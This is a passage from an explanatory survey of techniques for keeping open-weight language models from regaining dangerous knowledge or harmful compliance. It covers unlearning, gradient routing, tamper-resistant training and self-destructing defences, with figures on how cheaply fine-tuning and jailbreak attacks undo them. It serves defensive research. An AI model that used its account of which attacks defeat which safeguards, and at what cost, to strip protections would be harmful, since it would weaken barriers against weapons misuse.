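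To look for hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues also trained a simple statistical readout to find the right answers in the unlearned models' activations. It did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreaks quickly defeated the original Yi-34B but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after seven hours, although this test used only one question from each field. They concluded that RMU does more than mask information. They were mainly considering hosted models, where an attacker sees the answers but cannot reach the weights.

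### What a score at chance level shows

In 2024, Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. They added that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a plan. Later work supports the second claim better than the first.

A score at chance level shows that the model, when asked in the test's format, picks the right answer no more often than it would by guessing. That has some value on a hosted service, but it doesn't show why the model fails, and a method can produce such a score without removing anything. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, and its MMLU score by less than a point, by redirecting the model's activations while it ran. The method didn't change the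 weights, so everything the model had learned was still in the file, and anyone with the file could run it without the redirection.

RMU does change the weights, but later tests suggest that most of the knowledge survives. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, summarises the most thorough of these tests, by Lucki and colleagues. Fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed subjects restored most of its dangerous abilities. Those examples cannot have taught the model virology, so it must have kept that knowledge. Another attack, which did not change the weights, brought the biology score back to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. Lucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training. The readout that Li and colleagues used was evidently too simple to detect the remaining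 knowledge.

Newer methods make removed abilities harder to recover. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied a common method, negative preference optimisation, to Zephyr-7B, which left it with a biology score of 26 percent. Fine-tuning on 60 examples raised this to 63 percent, close to the score that Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning. A hardened version of the method held the score to 36 percent under the same attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes another improvement. A method that removes less also leaves less to recover, so the researchers also compared the old and new versions at points where both had removed almost the same amount. In this comparison too, the new version reduced what fine-tuning brought back but did not eliminate it. Fine-tuning on 60 examples is also a far milder attack than fine-tuning on the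 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used against filtered models.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be erased

Unlearning requires finding the relevant weights in a network that was not designed to keep subjects separate. An alternative is to choose before training which part of the network will store knowledge of a subject, then erase that part afterwards.

For each batch of text, the training algorithm computes changes to the model's weights, called gradients, and normally applies all of them. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of them depending on the text. They added extra neurons to a small network and trained it on children's stories. When a story mentioned forests or trees, they limited or reversed what the original neurons could learn from selected words in it, so that the extra neurons did most of the learning.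 After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the network on stories that didn't mention forests or trees to repair the damage.

Labels are never complete, and gradient routing copes with the gaps better than filtering out the labelled text does. When Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after a small amount of fine-tuning on such stories. They attribute this to what they call absorption. Training on the labelled text makes the chosen neurons good at a subject, and those neurons then also help to predict unlabelled text about it. This makes the prediction errors on that text small, so the rest of the network has little left to learn from it. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a chosen place in a model, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento"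 became associated with the same place.

With complete labels, filtering resisted fine-tuning best. Gradient routing did no better than RMU once the researchers accounted for the general damage that gradient routing had done to the model. They also routed 20 virology-related words in a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the chosen neurons hurt that model's predictions on ordinary text as much as on biology papers, and the difference between the two became clear only after a short repair.

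*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, describes a refined version of the method called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being about that subject can change only the reserved weights. The researchers switch those weights off for some of the ordinary text during training, so that the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the usual way. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

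Shilov and colleagues tested selective gradient masking by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They then measured how much fine-tuning the model needed to predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The masked model needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. So did a model trained on data strictly filtered to remove medicine, chemistry and earth science along with biology, while a model trained with only biology filtered out needed 325 steps. Masking had slightly weakened the model in general, which probably explains part of its resistance. The masked model and a filtered model with similar general performance recovered at the same rate in the later stages of fine-tuning.

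Masking differs more clearly from filtering when some of the data is mislabelled. Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish, but left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. With a fifth of it unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking, but learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000. If a filter had missed the same text, all 144 million tokens would have had their full effect. The share that leaked through was below 2 percent even with 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If that trend continued in much larger models, it would ease the problem of missed text, which may have defeated OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss. But Spanish is much easier to separate from English than weapons research is from medicine, and the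 models were too small to test on WMDP. Masking needed 5 to 6 percent more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

Later work has extended the approach to larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which Anthropic described in July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) attached separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run produced a model that could replace five separately filtered ones, and results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The model also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered models did, but the attack used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the lost ability, as with filtering. *Gradient Routing Localizes and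 Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied routing to models with up to 32 billion weights, but it trained add-on modules for finished models and left the models' own weights fixed. That can keep a new behaviour separate, but it can't move knowledge the model acquired in pretraining.

A developer who wants to publish such a model has to delete the modules first, since anyone who downloads a module can switch it on. The method also has to be part of pretraining, so it cannot help with a model already trained in the normal way.

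### Training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one

Lee and colleagues propose a method for existing models, based on their experiment with Korean. In that experiment, a network that started with random weights learned to act like a model without Korean, and it had no earlier knowledge to recover. In practice, a developer doesn't have a perfectly filtered model for a new network to imitate, but can make a rough substitute by unlearning.

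Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models. Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method to the teacher, then distilled it into a student of the same size that started with random weights. The student's training data may include documents about the removed subject, but the student learns to reproduce the teacher's poor predictions about them, not the text itself. The developer therefore doesn't have to label the whole training set. In these experiments, labelling less than 0.01 percent of it was enough.

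The students relearned Korean much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The same was true when the researchers removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. Distillation worked less well when unlearning had weakened the teacher more. In arithmetic, this happened with RMU, which left the teacher able to solve only 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 80 percent for a method that trains the model to spread its guesses evenly.

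Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it with distillation. They damaged it by shrinking its weights and mixing in random noise. More damage made the model more resistant to fine-tuning but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 percent as much compute. That is a modest saving for the developer of a very large model, but a developer who already plans to distil a model would need little extra compute.

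The method worked less well on dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's open-weight models, and tested it on WMDP. It made the removed knowledge harder to recover, but the MMLU score fell by almost five points, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers suspect that they trained too little, since their distillation used only 0.015 percent as much text as Google used in pretraining. Nobody has shown that the results for Korean and arithmetic carry over to weapons knowledge in a large model.

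### Implanting false beliefs

Some researchers have considered replacing dangerous knowledge with falsehoods, so that a model gives confident but wrong instructions. The evidence so far is discouraging. For example, the false documents that O'Brien and colleagues tried did not make their models noticeably harder to teach. Even a version that worked would have a serious side effect, because confident wrong answers, unlike refusals or gibberish, give a student or a laboratory safety officer no sign that anything is wrong. These users would be at greater risk of being misled than an attacker who could check the answers against published papers.

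### The cost in neighbouring knowledge

All these methods can damage legitimate knowledge close to the subject they remove. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that RMU hardly affected Zephyr-7B's MMLU scores in college biology and college computer science but sharply lowered its scores in virology and computer security, although the questions on those two subjects test introductory knowledge. The Wikipedia text in the retain set did not mark the boundary between virology and weapons research. Li and colleagues had collected harmless papers on biology and security to help mark such boundaries, but found that RMU worked better without them, because training on them tended to bring the removed knowledge back.

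A developer who checks only general ability will miss this kind of damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on three kinds of text: the text to forget, harmless text from the same field, and general text from Wikipedia. One measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU raised perplexity about 10,000-fold on the text to forget and about 100-fold on harmless text from the same field, but left it unchanged on general text. The model had become nearly useless for legitimate work in biology and security.

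They also measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the model's weights to each kind of text. With RMU, sensitivity changed only slightly more for the forbidden text than for closely related harmless text. With a variant called Adaptive-RMU, it changed about equally for both. Three other methods barely altered the model. Each method's results varied between models, so a developer can't rely on a good result from another model.

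Selective gradient masking may do less damage of this kind. In the Wikipedia experiment, the masked model predicted articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science better than the strictly filtered model, which was trained without them, but worse than the model whose training data lacked only the biology articles. It was also worse at biology than either filtered model. For abilities that depend on the same knowledge, Cloud and colleagues claim that routing may improve the trade-off, but not that it avoids the loss.

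Cybersecurity is probably the hardest case, because Li and colleagues expect that removing such knowledge could hurt defenders as much as attackers. They left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss. For hosted models, they suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned version and approved researchers the original. Masking and removable modules reduce the training this requires, since one run produces both versions. A developer who publishes weights has to choose a single version. If it lacks virology, vaccine researchers who need the subject will have to restore it by fine-tuning, and anything that makes this easier for them will also help attackers do it.

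## Training a model to withstand tampering

Unlearning methods usually don't account for the fine-tuning that may follow a model's release. Another line of research simulates tampering during training. The developer tampers with a copy of the model, measures the effect, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective.

### Blocking a task in advance

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed this approach, called task blocking, in *Self-Destructing Models* after reviewing the weaknesses of other protections. Limits on chip exports may stop somebody from training a large model, but adapting a finished one takes far less hardware. Licences constrain only people who respect them or whom a court can reach. Meta restricted access to the weights of its Llama model, but they leaked. Henderson and colleagues concluded that developers should expect anyone to be able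 to get the weights eventually, and should make the weights themselves as harmless as possible. They also hoped to give regulators more options, since repeated misuse of open models might otherwise lead them to restrict access.

A successfully blocked model stays useful for the tasks its developer wants, but adapting it to a harmful task takes so many examples or training steps that an attacker would rather train a model from scratch. Needing more examples matters when they are scarce, and more training steps require more computing power.

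Meta-learning normally means training a model so that it will learn new tasks quickly. Henderson and colleagues' method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), makes one task harder to learn instead. It simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model for several steps and adjusts the starting weights so that the attacker's results stay poor. Henderson and colleagues tested it on a small language model of an older type used mainly to classify text. They wanted the model to remain good at identifying people's professions but become hard to adapt to identifying their gender, and this largely worked. A simpler method, which penalised the unwanted ability without simulating the fine-tuning, did little to make the model harder to adapt.

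### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted the idea to a modern chatbot, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. To protect dangerous knowledge, they first trained the model to turn its activations on dangerous text into random noise, much as RMU pushes them off course. On its own, this safeguard gives way to fine-tuning. They then repeated the following cycle 750 times:

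1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. At several points in this simulated attack, measure how the copy handles dangerous text that it has not trained on.
3. Calculate which changes to the weights would have left the copy less useful to the attacker.
4. Apply those changes to the original model, together with changes that preserve its performance on ordinary text, and discard the copy.

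To simplify the third step, TAR assumes that any change to the original shifts the attacked copy by the same amount. The researchers can then calculate the correction for the copy and apply it directly to the original. An exact calculation would trace how a tiny change to the original alters each of the 64 steps that follow, which is impractical with billions of weights.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

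λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

θ stands for the original model's weights, and attack(θ) for the copy's weights after a simulated attack. D_TR is the dangerous text from the second step. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked copy is useless on that text. E is an average over several kinds of simulated attack, which keeps the model from becoming resistant to only one.

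The second half protects the model's ordinary abilities. L_retain is the usual loss for predicting text from D_retain, a collection of ordinary text, plus the squared difference between the model's activations and those it had before this stage of training. The numbers λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each goal counts. For biology, the researchers set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1. A change that lowers L_TR by 2 and raises L_retain by 5 then lowers the total by 3, because the drop in L_TR is multiplied by 4. If both numbers were 1, the same change would raise the total by 3.

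Much depends on the choice of L_TR. MLAC maximises the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps but was low again later in the attack, so an attacker only had to keep going. They got better results by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all next tokens. Llama 3 chooses among 128,256 tokens, and its entropy reaches a maximum of about 11.76 when every token is equally likely. By the end of training, the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions on dangerous text stayed close to this maximum throughout the simulated attack.

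### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, mostly 500 steps long. They added some of these attacks after the attacks broke earlier versions of the method. In the table below, dangerous knowledge is the score on WMDP questions, and general ability is the score on MMLU without the subjects closest to the one removed. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both tests.

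| | General ability, before attack | Dangerous knowledge, before attack | Dangerous knowledge, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, no safeguard | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
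| Cybersecurity, no safeguard | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU and TAR look about equally effective before an attack. Afterwards, RMU loses almost all of its effect in biology, while TAR keeps most of its effect. This was the first strong evidence that training could make a safeguard in a modern chatbot substantially harder to remove.

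TAR's average scores overstate its protection, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. In biology, the model scored 30 percent or below after 18 of the 26 attacks, but six attacks brought its score back to between 52 and 68 percent, compared with 70.5 for the undefended model. Results varied less in chemistry and cybersecurity, where the most successful attack restored slightly more than half of the undefended model's lead over guessing.

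Tamirisa and colleagues attribute the failures to differences between the real attacks and the ones they had simulated. They showed that a developer can patch a known gap. Adding one more kind of simulated attack cut the biology score after real attacks of that kind from 58.7 to 29.7 percent, and the average over all attacks from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. Patching helps less against attacks that nobody anticipates before release.

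TAR also lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 points, far more than RMU did. For biology, setting λ_TR to 1 instead of 4 would have kept the general score at 62.5 percent, but the average score after an attack would have been 39.9 percent. A developer can choose a setting between these two, but no setting tested avoided the loss of general ability.

The method's encouraging results concern specialist knowledge, and it did much less to preserve refusals. After five tampering attacks on a version trained to keep refusing harmful requests, jailbreak attempts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for ordinary refusal training. Before any tampering, jailbreaks succeeded more often against the TAR version (31.4 percent) than against the ordinary one (14.7 percent).

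A tamper-resistant model should still allow legitimate users to adapt it. When the researchers fine-tuned the biology version on economics texts, its economics score rose by five points and its dangerous-knowledge score by only two. But when the safeguard survived an attack, the model's general ability was poor afterwards. The researchers regard this as the attacker's problem, but note that it could affect honest users whose training data happens to include some of the restricted subject.

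### Letting the attack ruin the model

Some developers design safeguards to cause this damage. An attacker usually wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a safeguard can work by destroying the model's capabilities as the attacker makes it harmful again. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, call this strategy self-destruction and contrast it with anchoring, which tries to keep the model from becoming harmful at all. By this definition, TAR and MLAC are anchoring methods, even though Henderson and colleagues coined the phrase "self-destructing models" for MLAC.

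CTRAP, one of the self-destruction methods, first simulates an attack, as TAR does, but runs only one step of it. It then trains the attacked copy to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. If a real attack moves the weights in a similar direction, the model should lose its ability to hold a conversation.

SEAM works on the gradients, which describe how training would change the model's weights. If learning to give harmful answers requires raising one weight and lowering another, SEAM trains the model until those same changes would make it worse at ordinary tasks. It does this by minimising the cosine similarity between the gradient for harmful answers and the gradient for ordinary tasks, a number that is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A third method, SDD, teaches the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent answers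 about something else. Training it to give harmful answers then means undoing behaviour that its developers have tied to its general ability to follow instructions.

For a regulator, a safeguard of this kind would be nearly as good as anchoring if it worked, because the attacker would end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is too incapable to be useful. It is also harder to test. A model that answers harmful requests after an attack may or may not still be capable, so the tester has to measure both compliance and capability. The danger to honest users that Tamirisa and colleagues describe would presumably be greater too, since the model is designed to collapse.

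### Fifteen defences in four formulas

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning, 12 of them anchoring methods and three self-destruction methods. They found that the defences, despite their different names, use four basic formulas, which they call templates.

| Template | What the developer minimises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λ·L_c(θ) | Vaccine, VAA |
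| Removal of harmful information | L_align(θ) − β·L_h(θ) + α·R_purge(θ; D_h) | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λ·R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h) | TAR, MLAC, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c) | SEAM, SDD |

All four contain L_align, which keeps the released model safe and useful. It is the sum of L_s, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and L_c, which is low when it does ordinary tasks well. L_h is the loss on harmful answers, which an attacker wants to reduce. D_h and D_c are sets of harmful and ordinary examples, and α, β and λ set how much each part counts.

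In the robust-basin formula, δ is a small change to the weights or activations, and Δ is the set of changes the developer plans for. "Max" selects the change in Δ that does the most damage. Training reduces that worst-case damage, so the model should still refuse after a small change in any direction.

The formula for removing information subtracts L_h, so training makes harmful answers less likely. R_purge penalizes any usable structure in the model's activations on harmful text. RepNoise, for example, pushes these activations towards random noise, and RMU follows a similar principle.

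The look-ahead formula generalizes TAR's objective. SimAttack is the simulated attack, θ′ is the weights it produces, and R is the penalty the developer chooses to apply to those weights. If R penalizes harmful progress, the result is an anchoring method such as TAR. In CTRAP, R penalizes any general ability that the attacked copy still has.

The coupling trap makes a model get worse on ordinary examples as it improves on harmful ones, without simulating an attack. L_couple is low when this tradeoff holds. SEAM creates the tradeoff through the gradients, and SDD through its choice of training answers.

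Each of these formulas replaces the real attacker with something more limited: changes up to a certain size, the model's activations at release, an attack of fixed length, or a link between two abilities that further training may weaken. A real attacker chooses the length of the attack after release. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that a defence would lose its effect as the attacker moved the weights beyond what the developer had prepared for.

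### What happened when the attack continued

They tested the prediction on six of the 15 defences: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and a hardened form of unlearning. They built each defence into four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights, from the Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr families. They then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful answers for 3,375 steps at each of three learning rates, which determine how far each step moves the weights. This produced 72 runs, and they fine-tuned undefended copies in the same way for comparison. At 21 points in each run, an AI judge rated how useful the model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also tracked general ability with a set of 600 questions.

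In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end of training than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The defences failed most clearly on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where all six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

Zloczower and colleagues describe most of the defences as delaying an attack rather than preventing it, but the delay seems to have been short. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first third of the attack, over roughly the same stretch of training as in the undefended models.

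One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr. VAA concentrates its training on the safety examples that a model most easily forgets, and the defended Zephyr never scored above 0.069 for harmfulness at any learning rate. However, it answered only 42.5 percent of the general questions correctly at release, compared with 66.4 percent for the undefended version. VAA offered no such protection on the other three models, so a developer would have had to test it before relying on it.

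In some cases, tampering made the model more harmful but much less capable. With VAA on Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 45.5 to 25.5 percent, about what guessing would score on four-option questions. CTRAP is designed to cause such a collapse in general ability, but on Zephyr, general ability fell only from 57.4 to 50.1 percent while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and general ability improved.

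The researchers deliberately kept the attack simple. They varied only its learning rate and length and did not tailor it to any defence, so a more inventive attacker might have done better. But they ran each combination only once, used a single set of harmful examples, and did not test TAR, SEAM or any method that follows the information-removal formula.

Another limit, important for the debate about weapons, is that these runs measured whether a model would comply with harmful requests in general. Even the unlearning method, which its developers had designed to remove biological knowledge, was included as a way to preserve refusals. The 72 runs are therefore strong evidence against relying on hardened refusals, but weaker evidence about whether gaps in a model's knowledge can be hardened, where TAR had its better results.

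### Simulating a stronger attacker

If short simulated attacks give only short-lived protection, simulating longer ones may help. Tamirisa and colleagues had already seen signs of this when they lengthened TAR's simulated attacks from eight steps to 64 and real attacks took longer to make progress. But TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update to the original model, so lengthening the attacks quickly increases the computation required.

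*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a cheaper method, PATCHER, which uses each simulated attack many times. PATCHER fine-tunes a copy on harmful answers for 300 steps and subtracts the original weights from the attacked ones. The difference, written δ, is the direction and distance in which the attack moved the model. For the next 1,000 updates, the developer trains the model to give safe answers both with and without δ added to its weights:

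loss = α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

L is the loss on safe answers, and α, which the researchers set to one half, divides the weight between the attacked and unattacked models. After 1,000 updates, PATCHER runs a new attack and begins another round. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 steps of simulated attack. A method that ran a 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would need 4.5 million steps.

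The researchers support the design with a mathematical bound on σ, the relative error in the direction in which the developer adjusts the weights:

σ ≤ η · ( M₋·T_test + M₊·G·(T_test − T_train) ) + smaller terms

T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, and η is the learning rate. M₋ and M₊ describe how sharply the attacker's and the developer's losses curve, and G limits how large the attacker's gradients can be relative to the developer's. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term, which disappears when the two attacks are equally long. This justifies longer simulations, but the first term grows with the length of the real attack regardless of the simulation, so the bound is looser for longer attacks. The bound also assumes that both attacks use the same data and learning rate.

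In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps, gave it three sets of harmful requests, and counted the answers that an AI judge gave the top score for harmfulness. With PATCHER, 18.2, 18.1 and 26.5 percent of answers got that score, compared with 56.0, 38.8 and 58.6 percent with ordinary safety training. Vaccine and Booster did worse than ordinary safety training on all three sets. PATCHER also did better than its rivals on a Llama model with eight billion weights, though that model still gave fully harmful answers to between 26 and 56 percent of the requests.

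The size of PATCHER's advantage depends a good deal on the judge. Averaged over the three sets, PATCHER led ordinary safety training by about 30 percentage points when scored by the main judge. When the researchers had four other AI models rate the answers, PATCHER still came first each time, but its lead was only three to six points. The attack was also milder than the one in the 72 runs, because only a fifth of its examples were harmful.

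The researchers also report that PATCHER protected less well as the attacker used more examples, and much less well under some ordinary changes to the attacker's training settings, which in the worst case pushed the overall rate of harmful answers above 60 percent. Going from 50 to 300 simulated steps helped a great deal, but further increases helped less and less, perhaps because a long simulated attack drifts away from the path that a real one takes with different data. Refreshing δ every 200 updates instead of every 1,000 lowered the first of the three rates from 18.2 to 8.8 percent, so a developer can still gain some resistance by using more computing power.

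PATCHER's resistance may also make the model harder for honest users to fine-tune. On a test of school mathematics, the protected model scored 29.6 percent after full fine-tuning but only 17 to 20 percent after a kind that uses less compute and makes more restricted changes to the weights. Training a model to be insensitive to small changes can apparently reduce the effect of useful changes too.

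### How many steps a safeguard withstands

Researchers often express tamper resistance as the number of training steps a model can withstand. Outside tests tend to produce lower figures than developers' own tests. For example, O'Brien and colleagues give a figure of several hundred steps or fewer for earlier defences.

TAR shows how such a gap can arise. After its first release, an outside team led by Xiangyu Qi found that the outcome of a 1,000-step attack depended on the order of the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a bug that made their test attacks use data orders the simulated attacks had already used. After the bug was fixed, none of five runs of one attack made progress in the first 500 steps, but the results diverged after that. The published paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

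The PATCHER researchers also trained their own version of TAR for refusals. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, it gave fully harmful answers to 80 to 94 percent of requests, well above the rates for ordinary safety training. The comparison may be unfair to TAR because it needs an existing safeguard to build on, and the researchers deliberately started from models without one.

Step counts from different studies are hard to compare because a step can process any number of examples. Most of the 500-step attacks on TAR processed about 32,000 pieces of text, including repeats. That is more than the 3,375-step attacks in the 72 runs, which processed 27,000, or the 2,000-step attack on PATCHER, which processed 8,000. A rule that set a minimum number of steps would also have to specify the amount and kind of data.

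These studies also focus on fine-tuning, which is only one way to alter a downloaded model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should test a safeguard against every kind of change a user could make to the model's weights or internal activity. It reports that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across that range of changes.

Henderson and colleagues aimed to make tampering with a model more expensive than training one from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues set a similar limit, excluding attackers willing to spend a significant fraction of the pretraining cost, since they could train a model without safeguards. For a model like Llama 3, that fraction is vastly more than the cost of a few thousand steps of fine-tuning. None of these experiments tested a safeguard anywhere near that limit, and most of the safeguards weakened badly long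 before it.

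## Limits in principle and the cost of removing a safeguard

Better methods may fix some of the failures described so far, but no training method can fix those that result from publishing the weights and giving users full control of them.

### Why the attacker has the last move

A developer who publishes a model makes every decision about its safeguards before release. The attacker then chooses an attack with access to the finished model and often to a paper that explains how its defence works. In the 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues, every defended model became more harmful as fine-tuning continued. A developer can prepare for longer attacks but has to stop at some point, and the attacker can train past it. Zloczower and colleagues therefore argue that a durable defence has to hold against more training than its developers tried. They cite a rule of thumb from earlier research on attacks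 against AI systems, that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

The provider of a hosted model can update its defenses after each attack it detects, but someone who has downloaded the weights never has to accept an update.

Attackers can choose their methods after a model's weights are released, so the value of a safeguard depends on how much time, skill and money it takes to remove. Good locks prevent many burglaries because breaking them takes time and skill, even though burglars also choose their tools after the locksmith has finished.

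### Why the cost has a ceiling

Training fits a network's weights to the data supplied, and anyone who holds the weights can choose that data. If the released weights make a poor starting point, an attacker can overwrite some of them, or replace them all with random numbers and train a new model, which the old model's safeguards can't affect. An attacker with enough data and computing power can therefore build in any ability that training can produce, and never needs more of either than it would take to train such a model from scratch.

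Henderson and colleagues aimed for this ceiling, and Tamirisa and colleagues used it to decide which attackers to exclude. It assumes the attacker has the necessary text and expertise. The real ceiling is lower for many attackers. Someone who wants a single dangerous skill may manage with a smaller model, and someone who can download an equally capable model without safeguards has no reason to attack this one.

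There is no comparable minimum on the resources an attack requires. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that earlier methods for resisting fine-tuning came with no theoretical guarantee. Experiments can't supply one either. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests put only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, since a different attack might work better. A developer can measure the resources the best known attack requires, but somebody may find one that requires fewer the following month.

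### A worked example

*Deep Ignorance* reports how much text O'Brien and colleagues used both to train their models and to attack them. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, and their longest attack used 305 million, or about one token of fine-tuning for every 1,800 tokens of training (0.055 percent). By this measure, resistance would have to rise about 18-fold before an attack used one percent as much text as the original training, or 5.5 billion tokens.

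The result is somewhat different when measured in computing time. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, or 34 chip-hours, while a full training run took about 15,632 chip-hours on similar hardware. The attack therefore took 0.22 percent of the chip-hours used for training, and resistance would have to rise only 4.6-fold to bring that share to one percent. The two shares presumably differ because two chips ran less efficiently than the 128 used for training.

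The calculation converts chip-hours into money at a hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour. The larger model in the table below is also hypothetical, with 100 times as many weights and 15 trillion training tokens. The calculation assumes that cost grows in proportion to both the number of weights and the number of tokens, and that the attack on the larger model also uses 305 million tokens.

| | *Deep Ignorance* model | Hypothetical larger model |
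|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 6.9 billion | 690 billion |
| Training text | 550 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| Cost of training | $47,000 | $128 million |
| Cost of the attack | $102 | $10,200 |
| Attack as a share of training | 0.22% | 0.008% |
| One percent of training cost | $470 | $1.28 million |
| Rise in resistance needed to reach one percent | 4.6-fold | 125-fold |

For the smaller model, even a safeguard that met the one-percent target would cost less than $500 to remove. Casper and colleagues similarly observe that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Many individuals could pay even 18 times that amount.

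One percent is a serious amount of money for the larger model, but a safeguard that withstands the same 305 million tokens falls much further short of the target. Training costs grow with both the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from, while the cost of this attack grows only with the size of the model. The number of tokens a safeguard withstands would therefore have to grow with the training text to keep the attack at the same share of the training cost. In experiments on small models, filtering had a greater effect at larger sizes, which gives some hope that resistance might grow this way, but nobody has tested this on a model close to the size of the one in the table.

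These figures are also based on the *Deep Ignorance* attack, which may not be the one that needs the least training. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the strongly filtered model, its score on the biology questions reached about 62 percent after some 126 steps under one set of training conditions. Under another, it was still below 48 percent after 510 steps. The first result took far fewer steps than the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues report, but the two tests probably measured different things. The unfiltered model had scored only 53 percent on the full set of questions, so a filtered model that scores 62 percent has probably learned something about the test as well as the missing biology. Still, these results show how much an estimate of resistance can depend on the attacker's choices.

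A percentage of training cost is therefore a poor standard by itself. Whether a safeguard deters an attacker depends on how much removing it would cost and what resources the attacker has. A cost of $1.28 million would stop most individuals and many criminal groups. Rosati and colleagues warn that even requiring a substantial training budget deters only attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that wanted a weapon.

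### Whether data is the real obstacle

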